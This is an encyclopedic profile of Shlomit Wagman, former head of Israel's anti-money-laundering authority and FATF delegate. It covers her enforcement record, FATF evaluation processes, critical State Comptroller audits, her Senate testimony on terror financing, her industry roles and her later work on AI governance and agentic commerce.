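# Shlomit Wagman: from Israel's anti-money-laundering authority to AI governance at Harvard

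## Who is Shlomit Wagman, and what training did she bring to public office?

Shlomit Wagman is an Israeli lawyer and former financial regulator who now works on the governance of artificial intelligence. From 2016 to 2022 she headed the Israel Money Laundering and Terror Financing Prohibition Authority (IMPA), which collects and analyses reports of suspicious payments. In the same years she led Israel's delegation to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets world standards against illicit finance. She argues that states should oversee AI through a system modelled on the FATF, which she helped to run. She appears as Shlomit Wagman-Ratner in older Israeli articles, such as Globes' *FATF grants Israel observer status*.

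Most of the dates below come from the biography that Harvard Kennedy School publishes.

- **2001:** joint degree in law and business management, Hebrew University of Jerusalem
- **2003 to 2007:** fellow of the Information Society Project at Yale Law School, with a master's degree in 2005 and a doctorate in 2007
- **2007 to 2012:** adjunct lecturer at Tel Aviv University and Reichman University
- **2011 to 2015:** general counsel of IMPA, by the dates in The Jerusalem Post's *Meet Israel's 'money sheriff' fighting money laundering, terror funding*
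- **2015 to 2022:** head of IMPA, at first as acting head and from 2016 as director-general
- **2019 to 2021:** also acting director-general of the Israel Privacy Protection Authority
- **From 2022:** fellow at Harvard, where Wagman (2022) gave a seminar on regulating cryptocurrencies that April
- **By October 2023:** senior executive at Rapyd, a global payments company, and its chief regulatory and compliance officer at the time of an interview with Wagman (2025)
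- **Most recently:** founder of Integria AI, according to Forum Dvorah's *Shlomit Wagman*, which describes her time as a fintech executive as past

Her biographies give different English titles for her job at Israel's financial crime agency. Cybertech's *Dr. Shlomit Wagman* uses "chair", while Harvard's pages use both "director-general" and "CEO".

### Dirty money and clean money

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. A drug dealer cannot easily buy a flat with a suitcase of cash, so the dealer passes the cash through a restaurant's till or a chain of companies to make it look like business revenue. Terrorism financing often works the other way. Wagman told The Jerusalem Post that launderers turn "black" money "white", while the people who fund terrorism turn white money black. The original donor may believe that the gift is going to orphans.

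An investigator of terrorism financing therefore has to look for evidence of the crime in where the money is going rather than, as with laundering, where it came from. The sums also differ. The State Comptroller of Israel's *המאבק הכלכלי בפשיעה החמורה ובפשיעה המאורגנת* (2016), a report on the economic fight against serious and organised crime, cites Justice Ministry estimates of 10 to 15 billion shekels of criminal money a year in Israel alone. Wagman put the total cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at $500,000. A bank that watches only for large unexplained sums could easily miss the payments behind an attack.

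Governments nevertheless fight money laundering and terrorism financing with the same tools. They built these tools against laundering and extended them to terrorism financing after 2001, as Wagman (2023) told the US Senate's banking committee in *Combating the Networks of Illicit Finance and Terrorism*. The reasoning behind the tools is easiest to see with organised crime, which she discussed in a 2018 Globes interview, *Economic enforcement is having an impact*. A gang leader who expects to keep his fortune can sit out a prison term while his family spends it. If the state takes the fortune, an approach Wagman called the Al Capone model, he gains nothing by waiting, and his subordinates have less reason to stay loyal and more reason to testify.

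As evidence that it works, she said that the heads of Israel's main crime organisations were by then behind bars, though it is hard to tell how much of that was due to ordinary policing. The interviewer reminded her that Israel's Supreme Court had criticised the police for seizing property without warrants. She replied that the courts approve the final confiscation of 70 to 75 percent of the assets, which she took to show that the first requests were not exaggerated. The figure also suggests that the courts do not approve final confiscation for a quarter or more of what the police ask for.

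### From a bank's report to a police file

A financial intelligence unit is an agency that receives reports from banks and other firms about transactions that look suspicious. Its analysts study the reports and pass their findings to the police and the security services. Israel established its unit, IMPA, in 2002.

Wagman gave The Jerusalem Post an example of what a single report can lead to. A customer asked a bank to carry out an investment, and the bank refused. Banks must report even attempted transactions, so it told IMPA that something looked wrong and attached the contract. An analyst noticed handwriting on one of the pages, entered it into IMPA's system and found that a member of the writer's immediate family led one of Israel's most important criminal organisations. Soon afterwards, a different bank approved a deal on papers that left out the name. Wagman said earlier attempts to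 reach that organisation's money had all failed.

Most of the unit's advantage comes from pooling reports. Two banks may each have a vague worry about the same client without learning of the other's, but an agency that receives both reports can put them together. It can also ask its counterparts abroad for information. Israel's Justice Ministry might once have waited two or three years for another country to answer a request for financial evidence. According to Wagman, foreign financial authorities replied to her team within 24 hours.

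A court cannot use IMPA's findings as they stand, because the authority has a duty of secrecy and does not reveal its sources. The findings guide an investigation, and the police must then gather evidence they can present in court. Wagman joked to Globes that the authority's material must itself be "laundered" before it becomes evidence. IMPA's role is usually no longer visible by the time of an indictment, so it is difficult for outsiders to judge how much a conviction owes to its work.

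The same interviewer objected that IMPA had become Big Brother and had turned the private sector into an informer. Wagman answered that banks are closest to the criminal, that for years they had preferred to ignore the signs of crime, and that the duty to report applies equally to banks in Honduras and India. Her answer is a good explanation of why states chose banks for the job, but it doesn't address how much information about innocent customers the agency ends up holding.

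### How the FATF puts pressure on countries

Honduras and India have the same duty because of the FATF. In 2023 the FATF had 39 members, including most of the G20 countries, and together with nine associated regional bodies it covered more than 200 jurisdictions.

The FATF's work starts with its forty Recommendations. Under these standards, governments must be able to investigate and punish illicit finance and confiscate the money. They must also have a financial intelligence unit and place duties on private firms. A bank, for example, has to identify its customers, monitor their accounts, keep records, screen names against lists of designated terrorists and report anything suspicious. Wagman calls the standards mandatory, though the FATF's own text "calls upon" countries to implement them. The standards get their force from the inspection that comes next and the publicity that may follow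 it.

The inspection is a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries judge how well a country meets the standards. The FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes a process of up to 18 months. The FATF's president appoints the assessors from a pool of trained national experts, and the country under review has no say in the choice. The team spends about four months comparing the country's laws with the forty Recommendations. It then identifies the areas that matter most, given the country's economy and risks, and visits the country to find out whether the laws work.

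That visit is now the main part of the exercise. The FATF used to concentrate on legislation, but it found that countries could pass every required law and still get poor results, so a country must now prove to assessors that its measures are effective in eleven areas. The country may comment on the draft report and meet the assessors in person, but the assessors decide on the text and the ratings they propose.

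The draft then goes to the plenary, the meeting of the FATF's members, where the assessed country has no vote. The other members can overrule a finding only by consensus, so a single member can block a better rating even if many others support the government.

Countries have had long gaps between these examinations because earlier rounds lasted ten years on average. The FATF has shortened the current round to six years, and in October 2025 it adopted the first two reports under the new rules.

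The FATF draws directly on the results for its two public lists, according to FinIntegrity's (2026) guide to the process. In October 2026 the blacklist included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, Finanssivalvonta. The FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to dealings with all three. It also asks countries to close the branches of North Korean banks and end correspondent relationships with them, the arrangements by which banks make payments for one another across borders.

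The grey list is for countries that have serious failings and have committed to an action plan with deadlines. The FATF (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco came off in October, which left 18. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that Vietnam had received a warning for its slow progress.

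The grey list hurts countries in a less obvious way, through the decisions of private firms. The FATF does not require banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries, and Finanssivalvonta tells Finnish firms that they should not cut off whole classes of customers. But Wagman told the Senate that listing puts "severe pressure" on a country by marking it as high-risk and limiting its banks' part in the global market. Both accounts can be right, because a bank in London that handles a payment from a grey-listed country has to pay to examine it and risks a penalty if it misses something. The bank may well decide that the business is not worth having, even though nobody has ordered it to stop.

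Wagman does not quantify this pressure in her testimony, and the pressure clearly has limits. Iran has failed to carry out most of a 2016 action plan and remains on the blacklist. Threatening a country's access to foreign banks probably works best when the country still has much of that access to lose.

### A lawyer's training

Wagman came to this system through law. She is from Arad, a desert town far from Israel's centre, and earned her joint degree at the Hebrew University with high honours. She then clerked for Aharon Barak, the chief justice of Israel's Supreme Court, before going to Yale for a master's degree (LL.M.) and a J.S.D., a research doctorate in law that some of her biographies call a Ph.D. The Jerusalem Post dates the master's to 2003, but Harvard Kennedy School's date of 2005 is safer because her Yale fellowship began in 2003.

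That fellowship was at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, which the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin founded and directed. The clearest sign of her early interest in regulating technology came out of the fellowship. It is *Cybercrime* (Balkin, Grimmelmann and colleagues, 2007), a volume she edited with five others, and it is about how policing changes when crimes take place on networks. Identity theft and computer viruses cross borders but police forces do not, so investigators need new tools, which also let the state watch people who have done nothing wrong.

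The book covers the new crime scene, new crimes, and then the people who police them, their tools and the legal procedures they must follow. Balkin and the other editors included a chapter by Lee Tien on "architectural regulation", the steering of behaviour through the design of technology. Helen Nissenbaum wrote about where computer security meets national security, and Kim Taipale about how security and privacy might coexist.

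These are close to the questions Wagman later faced in office, first at an agency that mines financial data and then also at the one that protects privacy. But the book is weak evidence of what she thought in 2007, because she wrote none of its ten chapters, and Balkin and Nimrod Kozlovski wrote the introduction. Her doctorate might be better evidence, but neither Harvard's biography nor the author note at American Banker's *Shlomit Wagman* gives its subject. Her degrees are in law and business, not computing, but she did spend four years among scholars of internet law when the field was young.

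Before she entered government, she practised law at two leading firms, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz in New York and Gross-Hodak (now GKH) in Israel. She also taught as an adjunct in Israel for five years, the last of which overlapped with her job as general counsel (chief in-house lawyer) at IMPA.

She held that post from 2011 to 2015 under Paul Landes, who had already begun working to bring Israel into the international bodies that fight illicit finance. IMPA's general overview, *סקירה כללית*, lists representing Israel in such bodies among its functions, alongside its work on investigations. As its general counsel, she would have seen the FATF's rules from the perspective of a country that had to meet them.

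By September 2015 she was acting head. An interview from that month, *Adv. David Fohrer interviews Dr. Shlomit Wagman* (2015), first ran in the newspaper Haaretz, and her old firm, GKH, republished it. It dealt with the duty of lawyers and accountants to identify their clients and assess the risk that they are laundering money, a delicate subject to raise with her own profession. Three years later she told Globes that professional launderers are often lawyers or accountants, and that legal privilege makes the lawyers especially hard to investigate.

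## What did she do at the head of IMPA and in the FATF?

Before Wagman took over IMPA, people treated it as a database that gave answers at the press of a button. She told Globes in 2018 that the real work was complicated financial analysis, mapping how money moves through a criminal network and identifying its most important members.

### Looking for the launderer

She showed the interviewer one of these maps on her office computer. It had no names, only hundreds or perhaps thousands of bubbles connected by lines. The bigger a bubble, the more important that group was to the network. Without a map, an investigator could easily waste time on a small group at the edge, and Wagman wanted to find the major groups that linked many others. She was especially interested in professional launderers, who move money for many criminals at once and may hold shares or accounts on their behalf.

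One of the maps came from a case in which the police had asked IMPA about several suspects. Wagman found that a single lawyer connected all of them and was laundering their money. Identifying the launderer is more useful to the police than a file on any one suspect, because the launderer's accounts can lead them to property that several criminals have hidden under other people's names.

The police also need to find the property early, because suspects who hear of an investigation can move their money. Wagman told The Jerusalem Post that by the time officers arrive to arrest someone at five in the morning, her authority has mapped all the relevant assets. Often the state has already frozen a substantial part of them, sometimes in other countries.

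One case in the FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2018), the evaluation that led to Israel's membership, supports her account of the method. IMPA suspected that someone was running an underground bank at Israel's diamond exchange, and it alerted the police on its own initiative. It then sent 15 requests to five foreign financial intelligence units, which replied with details of the suspects' companies and bank accounts. Investigators seized money, diamonds and real estate. The courts convicted several of the accused, and the state confiscated more than 12 million shekels.

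The method is harder to use against people who avoid banks. Wagman said that gangs in Israel's Arab communities dealt in cash and gold, and that few people around them would talk. Without giving figures, she said that IMPA still mapped a large amount of their property within a couple of months, and that some major gangs then collapsed and others left the country.

### More staff, more reports and a scoring engine

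Globes reported in September 2018 that IMPA's staff had grown by 50 percent under Wagman. By early 2022 it had more than doubled, to 120, according to The Jerusalem Post. The FATF counted 78 employees in 2018, including 28 in the research and analysis department, plus 27 outsourced workers who mostly entered data. IMPA would have had to grow by about half after that count to reach 120, unless the later figure includes contractors.

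The workload grew almost as fast. IMPA received about 78,000 reports of unusual activity in 2016 and about 147,000 in 2021, so much of the extra staff time probably went to handling the additional reports.

In the years before the evaluation, IMPA's analysts used scoring models, software that ranks people and companies by how suspicious their transactions look. One project picked out 96 people with unusual cash dealings, and another found 14 suspicious names in reports from members of the stock exchange. The scores alone could not show how many of them had committed a crime. In 2018 IMPA was testing a broader risk-scoring engine, which it planned to complete in 2019.

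In 2022 Wagman told The Jerusalem Post that IMPA used machine learning to choose its next investigations. The agency adjusted its searches for terrorism financing, where analysts look for small, odd payments and fictitious invoices. She hoped better tools would eventually let her team prevent crimes, within the limits of privacy law.

IMPA also won awards in 2016 and 2021 from the Egmont Group, a network of more than 160 financial intelligence units. Wagman called the competition "the Olympics". Harvard Kennedy School describes the prize as one for the best financial investigation, so the awards are better evidence of IMPA's best work than of its usual performance. The 2016 award came so early in her term that the winning case may well have begun under her predecessor, Paul Landes.

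### From the blacklist to membership

According to the annual report for 2020 of the Israel Money Laundering and Terror Financing Prohibition Authority (IMPA), Israel was on the FATF's blacklist in 2000, the year it passed its law against money laundering. Much of the improvement came before Wagman ran the agency. The government made criminal money a primary target in 2006. In 2013 MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional counterpart to the FATF, found that Israel met or largely met 14 of the 16 standards it considered most important. Wagman was IMPA's general counsel by then, so she shares credit for the later years of this work.

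Israel became an observer at the FATF in February 2016 and needed a successful mutual evaluation to become a member. Wagman recalls that the process took two and a half years and included a three-week visit by ten evaluators, who interviewed officials from the security services and even the Mossad. According to the official record, the visit was slightly shorter, from 6 to 22 March 2018, and the team consisted of six assessors, from Ireland, Britain, Germany, India, Guernsey and Singapore, and three members of the FATF's staff. The FATF adopted their report in October and admitted Israel on 10 December (FATF, 2018).

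The assessors rated how well Israel's measures worked in eleven areas, on a scale of high, substantial, moderate and low.

| Rating | Areas |
|---|---|
| High | Use of financial intelligence; confiscation; investigation and prosecution of terrorism financing |
| Substantial | Understanding of risk and coordination; international cooperation; transparency of companies and trusts; investigation and prosecution of money laundering; prevention of terrorism financing and related sanctions |
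| Moderate | Supervision; preventive measures by private firms; sanctions against the financing of weapons of mass destruction |

IMPA was closely involved in all three areas rated high. Israel did worse at getting firms to prevent laundering, and the assessors wanted "major improvements" there. Estate agents and dealers in precious metals had no duties under the system. Lawyers and accountants did not have to report suspicious transactions, although Wagman had named both professions as common sources of professional launderers.

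Biographies of Wagman present these results as a ranking, with Israel in the "top three" or even the "top 2" in the world. The claim dates from 2018, when Israel joined the FATF. Israel Hayom's *Israel joins watchdog group combating terror financing, money laundering* (2018), which relied on the Justice Ministry, said the FATF had called Israel's work "one of the three most effective efforts in the world". But the evaluation does not rank countries. A ministry could have worked out a ranking from the FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, which lists countries' ratings side by side. The result would depend on how it weighted the eleven areas, and in 2018 many countries had not yet gone through that round.

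The Jerusalem Post's interview has a narrower claim, which lists Israel with the United States, Britain and Russia as countries with highly effective enforcement against terrorism financing. That is four countries, in one area out of eleven. The best guide is a speech in which the FATF (2020) credited Israel with "one of the strongest mutual evaluations". The ratings support that description, but not a place in a top three.

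### Her offices in the FATF

According to Harvard Kennedy School's biography, Wagman headed Israel's delegation to the FATF, co-chaired its "operational working group", sat on the Steering Group that advises the FATF's president, and was nominated for president. American Banker's author note instead describes her as chair of the "risk working group".

According to the FATF's 2020 speech, Israel had nominated her to co-chair the "operational Risks, Trends and Methods Group", so the two biographies are describing the same body under different names. The speech also supports "co-chair" over "chair". Her own biography is the evidence for her seat on the Steering Group and her nomination for president, a post she never held.

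The group she co-chaired studies how criminals and terrorists raise and move money. Its work is ongoing because criminals look for new routes as countries close the old ones, and the FATF publishes the research so that governments can see which risks they face. Wagman described one such method to The Jerusalem Post. A supplier buys toys or cocoa for a legitimate sale, and the front man who delivers the goods also secretly hands over money for Hamas. Customs officers are unlikely to notice, since most of them check whether the importer has paid the duty, not whether the price makes sense.

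### Rules for cryptocurrency

The FATF treats this research as separate from writing standards, and its *Annual Report 2020-2021* covers them in separate chapters. Wagman's office therefore does not mean she wrote the FATF's rules on cryptocurrency. The FATF extended its standards to digital assets in October 2018, when Israel was still an observer, and finalised the amendments in June 2019, according to the FATF (2020). She may have contributed as head of a delegation, but her Harvard biography describes her regulation of cryptocurrencies only as a national reform.

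The FATF's standards give virtual asset service providers, such as cryptocurrency exchanges, much the same duties as banks. In November 2021, Israel applied similar duties to these providers and to other digital financial services. A company must report certain transactions above 50,000 shekels (roughly €11,700 at the exchange rate in the 2018 evaluation), whether or not it suspects the customer. The threshold is 5,000 shekels for countries with a high risk of terrorism financing, which makes sense because an attack can require little money.

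IMPA had already come across 300 different virtual coins and millions in suspicious funds, but it had to look for them without regular reports from the industry. Wagman argued that the rules would also help honest companies by making clear what the state expected of them. She thought cryptocurrency could be traced, because anyone can read the public record of transactions on a blockchain, but she said smaller institutions lacked the skill to analyse it.

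The rules also closed an older gap. Israel's State Comptroller reported in *Anti-Money Laundering Regime in Israel* (2022) that from October 2018 to November 2021 no anti-money-laundering order was in force for money service businesses, such as currency exchanges, except for their clearing of cheques. Israel's national risk assessment, published in November 2017, had classed this sector as high-risk. The gap lasted for almost three years after Israel's anti-money-laundering system had earned it FATF membership. The Capital Market Authority, not IMPA, was responsible for supervising the sector.

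The FATF's country page, *Israel*, lists the country as "largely compliant" on new technologies in 2022. That is one step below its 2018 rating, which assessors had based on the standards before they covered cryptocurrency.

### Heading the privacy authority as well

From 2019 to 2021 Wagman was also acting head of Israel's Privacy Protection Authority. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government had the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, monitor citizens to trace infections. The Supreme Court limited the practice, and the Justice Ministry told The Jerusalem Post that the court had adopted the privacy authority's position. The ministry said the same of a ruling that struck down legislation on passing citizens' health data to local councils. IMPA and the privacy authority were both part of the ministry, so it had an interest in presenting their work favorably, and its statement does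 not show how much the privacy authority's view influenced the judges.

The Shin Bet was also one of IMPA's closest partners in tracing terrorism financing. Wagman's office supported limits on the Shin Bet's powers, which is some evidence that she took the privacy job seriously.

The two jobs had conflicting aims. A financial intelligence unit becomes more useful as it collects and connects more data, while a privacy regulator exists partly to ask whether the state needs so much. In 2018, IMPA's database held about 16.3 million reports of cash deposits, transfers and similar transactions, and another 540,000 reports of unusual activity, in a country of about 8.5 million people. IMPA protected the database well against intruders by limiting access to its own officers, who needed a biometric check, a smart card and a password. But good security does not settle whether the state should hold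 the data at all, and it would have been awkward for Wagman to raise that question about an agency she ran.

### How much did the courts let the state keep?

Wagman answered critics of police seizures by saying that the courts ultimately confiscate 70 to 75 percent of the assets. The critics had in mind a case in which police without a warrant took jewellery off a couple's bodies and art off their walls. She would not discuss the case in detail and pointed out that she did not set policy on seizures, but she said the court had released 6 million shekels to the couple and left the seizure of another 80 million in place.

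The FATF's evaluation gives very similar percentages, but for broader measures. Prosecutors requested less than the police had seized, and courts granted about 75 percent of what they requested, including taxes and compensation to victims. About 70 percent of seized assets eventually went to the state, counting fines and taxes.

The figure is much lower if only confiscation is counted. From 2014 to 2016 the authorities seized €506 million, asked the courts to confiscate €303 million and obtained €118 million, about 23 percent of what they had seized. Some of the remaining cases were still in progress, so the final share should be higher. But the gap weakens her argument, because money that goes toward a tax bill or a fine doesn't prove that the original property came from crime.

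The claim in her Harvard biography that IMPA's work led to the seizure of "billions" is plausible if it means shekels over her whole term. According to the same data, Israel's authorities seized about €400 million (1.7 billion shekels) in 2016 and 2017. The "billions" would then be a total for all seizures in the country, and the state may later have had to return many of them.

### What the State Comptroller found

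At a holiday party in 2018, guests who learned what Wagman did asked her what they were getting in return for their banks' onerous questions. She answered that the leaders of the main criminal organisations were behind bars. But the State Comptroller, who audits the government, reported in 2022 that none of the regulators had ever examined what the anti-money-laundering system cost the firms they supervised.

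The Comptroller's staff carried out that audit from December 2020 to September 2021 and examined the whole system, not only IMPA. They praised Israel's entry into the FATF and IMPA's coordination of the work. They also found that IMPA had shared very little with the regulators who supervise banks and other firms, partly because the government had not completed the necessary regulations.

A second audit, the State Comptroller of Israel's *Israel Money Laundering and Terror Financing Prohibition Authority* (2023), was much more critical of IMPA. It relies mostly on data from 2017 to 2021, when Wagman was in charge. A parliamentary subcommittee released only parts of it, for reasons including state security.

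The problems began with data entry. A third of the unusual activity reports arrived by post, courier, hand or fax, and by 2020–2021 about 50,000 had yet to be entered into the database, partly because of the pandemic. In October 2021 IMPA dealt with the backlog by no longer typing in details from attachments, which affected 230,000 reports over the following year. The handwriting in Wagman's example of the rejected bank deal was on such an attachment. An analyst who opened the file could still have found a clue like this, but a database search would probably have missed it.

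IMPA then passed on only 5 percent of the unusual activity reports it received. Banks report many transactions that turn out to be innocent, so a low share is not necessarily a failure. But IMPA had not graded the reports in a way that justified holding back the rest, so neither the police nor the public could tell whether those were harmless. The state was collecting far more information than it used, which makes it harder to dismiss the complaint that banks had become informers.

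IMPA was also slow to answer requests. It took more than a month to send 29 percent of its replies, although Wagman had said that one of her analysts could do in an hour what would take ten police officers a long time. About 80 percent of replies to the Tax Authority took more than a month, and the Tax Authority began asking for less because the answers came too late to use.

The police got more help from IMPA, but not always much. Of the 887 IMPA replies they gave feedback on, at least 59 percent contained relevant information, but at least 67 percent offered no new direction for the investigation. Of 60 major reports that IMPA sent the police on its own initiative from 2018 to 2020, 52 led to no investigation. IMPA told the public that 30 percent of its reports in 2020 were self-initiated, when the true figure was 11.54 percent.

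The State Comptroller of Israel also asked prosecutors about 26 cases from 2020 in which the state had seized 144 million shekels. The prosecutors considered IMPA's contribution relatively significant in cases worth 20 million, of which the state had already returned 12 million. These figures may understate IMPA's role, because prosecutors may not know where a lead came from. The auditors did not determine whether the weakness lay with IMPA or with the agencies that used its work.

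The Comptroller's review and the FATF's, which rated Israel "high" for financial intelligence, disagree less about the facts than they seem to. The FATF's assessors also knew that few of IMPA's own leads had started an investigation (8.5 percent, according to police feedback). They gave the top rating anyway because they were judging the whole country's use of financial intelligence and had seen complex cases in which IMPA's work mattered a great deal. Israeli officials had supplied those cases and the sample reports that impressed the assessors, whereas the Comptroller's staff analysed IMPA's databases themselves.

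## How did she move from government to Harvard, and what does she work on now?

Wagman left IMPA in 2022 and was at Harvard by April of that year, when she gave her seminar on regulating cryptocurrencies. Harvard Kennedy School (2022) listed her as a research fellow at its Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government (M-RCBG), which works on policy questions that involve both the state and private companies. It also listed her as a visiting researcher at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard Law School's centre for the study of the internet and society.

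M-RCBG has many former officials among its research fellows. Harvard Kennedy School's list includes Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England.

By October 2023 Wagman had also joined the GETTING-Plurality Research Network, a group of scholars and practitioners who work on governing new technology. The network is part of the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, which looks for ways to make democratic institutions work better in a large, digital society. The political philosopher Danielle Allen directs the lab, and Wagman was a policy fellow there for the academic years 2023 to 2025. Harvard Kennedy School's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* now lists her as an alumna, so American Banker's author note, which still places her at the lab, is out of date.

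Her M-RCBG fellowship is the best documented of her current posts. In May 2026, her Harvard Kennedy School profile still listed it, along with the Berkman Klein position, but not the network.

She also took part in the arguments at Harvard over the war in Gaza. In late October 2023 she gave a lecture there under extra security, called "Financing Terror" to avoid naming Hamas. She discussed it in a CTech interview, *Hamas’ attack cost them billions, their financial bunker needs to be destroyed*. She thought donors who were abandoning Harvard were making a mistake and should instead make their money conditional on teaching that reflected a pro-Israeli narrative. She also approved of law firms refusing to hire students who had joined anti-Israel demonstrations.

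### A joint paper on governing AI

Wagman's main academic work from the Allen Lab is *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024), a paper with five co-authors. She and her co-authors argue that governments have treated AI mostly as a source of risks to classify and contain. They want governments to also decide what the technology should be for, and to spend heavily on public goods, skilled staff and democracy. They propose "human flourishing" as the goal, which they think depends on stable democracy and on people having economic power.

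The paper lists six tasks for governments. They should reduce the harm from making and using AI, block people who want to misuse it, and make sure humans can notice and control abilities that emerge unexpectedly. They should also find uses of AI that serve the public, develop a skilled workforce, and strengthen the democratic institutions that steer technology.

The paper makes a useful distinction between two ways an AI system can do damage. Suppose a court uses software to help decide who gets bail. If the developers trained it on racially biased data, its recommendations may repeat the bias, which Allen and colleagues call a capabilities risk. Judges may also rely on the software so much that they hardly decide anything themselves, and the public may lose respect for the courts. This is an interaction risk, and a regulator who tested only the software would probably miss it.

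Allen and colleagues also argue that governments don't have to choose between addressing present harms, such as bias, and addressing threats to humanity's survival, because they can give the two problems to different institutions. But those institutions would still compete for money and politicians' attention, so governments would still face part of the choice when setting budgets.

Readers cannot tell which ideas were Wagman's, because the authors are listed alphabetically and state that they "contributed evenly". The underlying philosophy, "power-sharing liberalism", is Allen's. Of the tasks the paper discusses, blocking bad actors is the closest to Wagman's experience. The network's funders included Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. The paper deals mainly with national institutions, and Wagman's proposal for an international regime is separate.

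### What she asked the Senate to do

Wagman testified before the US Senate Banking Committee on 26 October 2023, less than three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel. The committee had asked her to focus on cryptocurrency.

Many countries had yet to apply the FATF's rules to cryptocurrency exchanges, and a terrorist group needs only one badly supervised exchange to move its money. Wagman therefore proposed a public grey list of countries that neglect these rules, including the Travel Rule, which requires an exchange to send the names of the sender and recipient with a transfer. The FATF would then recommend that its members' banks and exchanges apply extra checks to cryptocurrency dealings with those countries. If a country still did nothing about a bad exchange, other governments could consider sanctioning the exchange itself.

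Several of her proposals were meant to help authorities act faster. A cryptocurrency transfer can cross a border at any hour, so she wanted intelligence and police agencies to cooperate around the clock, as they already did against ransomware. She also wanted more power for FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, which she said could not freeze money linked to terrorism or make a bank answer follow-up questions. She proposed letting it freeze such funds for a limited period, for example 24 to 72 hours, and said similar powers existed across the European Union.

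A short freeze gives investigators time to act before the money disappears. It also lets an agency stop someone's payments on suspicion alone, and a mistaken freeze could leave a small business unable to pay its staff. Wagman's time limit reduces that danger, but she does not explain in her testimony how a customer could challenge a freeze.

She also asked for the UN Security Council to designate Hamas a terrorist organisation. The United States and the European Union had already done so, but banks elsewhere did not necessarily check for Hamas, especially when they dealt in other currencies. A UN designation would apply everywhere. A week later, Wagman told CTech that Russia's influence on the Security Council made this difficult. She said American and European sanctions were the next best option because most transactions eventually pass through dollars or euros.

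Wagman also proposed a credible international evaluation of the Palestinian Authority's financial system. She thought such a review would have put the Authority on the FATF's grey list. She relied on public information, and as a former head of Israel's delegation she was not a neutral judge. She also questioned the professional competence of MENAFATF, the FATF's regional partner for the Middle East and North Africa, which evaluates several of the countries most exposed to terrorism financing.

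Estimates of how much Hamas had raised in cryptocurrency were in dispute at the time. The Wall Street Journal had reported that month that Hamas and allied groups received large sums, and members of Congress repeated the figures. Elliptic, the blockchain analytics company whose data the newspaper had used, replied that there was no evidence of Hamas receiving significant donations this way. Chainalysis, a competitor, explained that an estimate can be far too high if an analyst counts everything in the wallet of a money changer who serves Hamas and many other customers.

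Wagman told the Senate that "tens of millions of dollars" in virtual assets had links to Hamas, but she did not explain what counted as a link. She also gave a firmer figure, saying that the authorities had seized at least $7.3 million by July 2021.

Even the larger number is small next to the other income she described to CTech. She said Iran gave Hamas $30 million to $100 million a year, Qatar gave it another $200 million to $450 million, and Hamas had an investment portfolio worth billions. She called state money Hamas's primary source of funding. If she was right, stricter cryptocurrency rules would not have affected most of its income.

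She had some evidence that pressure on cryptocurrency worked. After Israel had frozen and seized many accounts, Hamas announced in April 2023 that it would stop raising money in Bitcoin, to protect its donors. But the earlier seizures had covered more than 20 kinds of virtual asset, so Hamas could give up Bitcoin and still use other cryptocurrencies. According to Wagman herself, Hamas was asking for cryptocurrency donations again that October, when Israeli police froze the accounts.

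### Her work for companies

When she testified, Wagman was also an executive at the payments company Rapyd, which had announced her as its global chief regulation and compliance officer on 18 July (Rapyd, 2023). Its chief executive, Arik Shtilman, called the appointment a major step toward selling shares to the public.

In that job, she was soon working on terrorism financing again. She told CTech that on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, she instructed Rapyd to search for terms such as "Gaza Now" to stop Hamas from collecting donations through the company. Within minutes, she said, people across the industry had formed groups with Israeli military intelligence staff to find suspicious accounts. Keyword searches can also flag people raising money for civilians in Gaza, and Wagman did not say how many accounts the companies blocked or how many of those had any connection to Hamas.

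She still worked for Rapyd in April 2025. By June 2026 Cybertech described the job as past, though the date she left is unclear.

In February 2026 she became a strategic adviser to Hawk, as FinTech Global's *Hawk appoints Dr Shlomit Wagman as strategic advisor* (2026) reported. Hawk sells AI software that helps financial firms detect fraud and money laundering. In Hawk's announcement, Wagman said she was "very impressed" by its technology, which she said uncovers new patterns of crime. Hawk also hired another FATF veteran as a strategic adviser, Marshall Billingslea, who is a former president of the organization.

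Forum Dvorah says Wagman founded Integria AI. There is very little public information about the company, and it is unclear what it sells or whether it has customers.

Wagman has worked for firms that sell or need compliance technology while publicly arguing for more of it. In 2023 she urged the Senate to have authorities share intelligence with trusted "RegTech" companies, which make software for complying with regulations. In 2025, while at Rapyd and the year before Hawk hired her, she said the industry must invest in technology to detect deepfakes and called the existing tools underfunded.

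Wagman's commercial ties do not make her wrong. She had been promoting better financial analysis since her time at IMPA, and someone who believes in these tools might naturally go to work for the companies that make them. She also told CTech that Hamas's supporters had used Rapyd among other payment companies, which was unflattering to her employer. But she praised Hawk's product while advising the company, and her views on how much the industry should spend need support from someone who doesn't stand to gain from that spending.

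She has disclosed her private-sector work unevenly. She told the Senate about her job at Rapyd, but her 2026 Harvard profile mentions neither Rapyd nor Hawk, though it includes the law firms where she worked decades ago. The abstract of a lecture she gave at M-RCBG nine days after FinTech Global's report on Hawk lists only her public offices and her fellowship, though she may have mentioned Hawk in the lecture itself.

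### When an AI agent does the shopping

That lecture, *Synthetic Agents, Real Money* (Wagman, 2026), dealt with agentic commerce, in which AI agents search, negotiate, buy and invest on behalf of people or companies. She had already described the idea in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in April 2025. A driver might order a pizza by voice, or an agent might buy shares when they reach a target price. The agent would also choose the cheapest way to pay, whether by bank transfer, card or cryptocurrency.

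Part of this has already happened. Large language models can now complete a purchase in the same conversation where they helped someone choose the product, as Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* notes.

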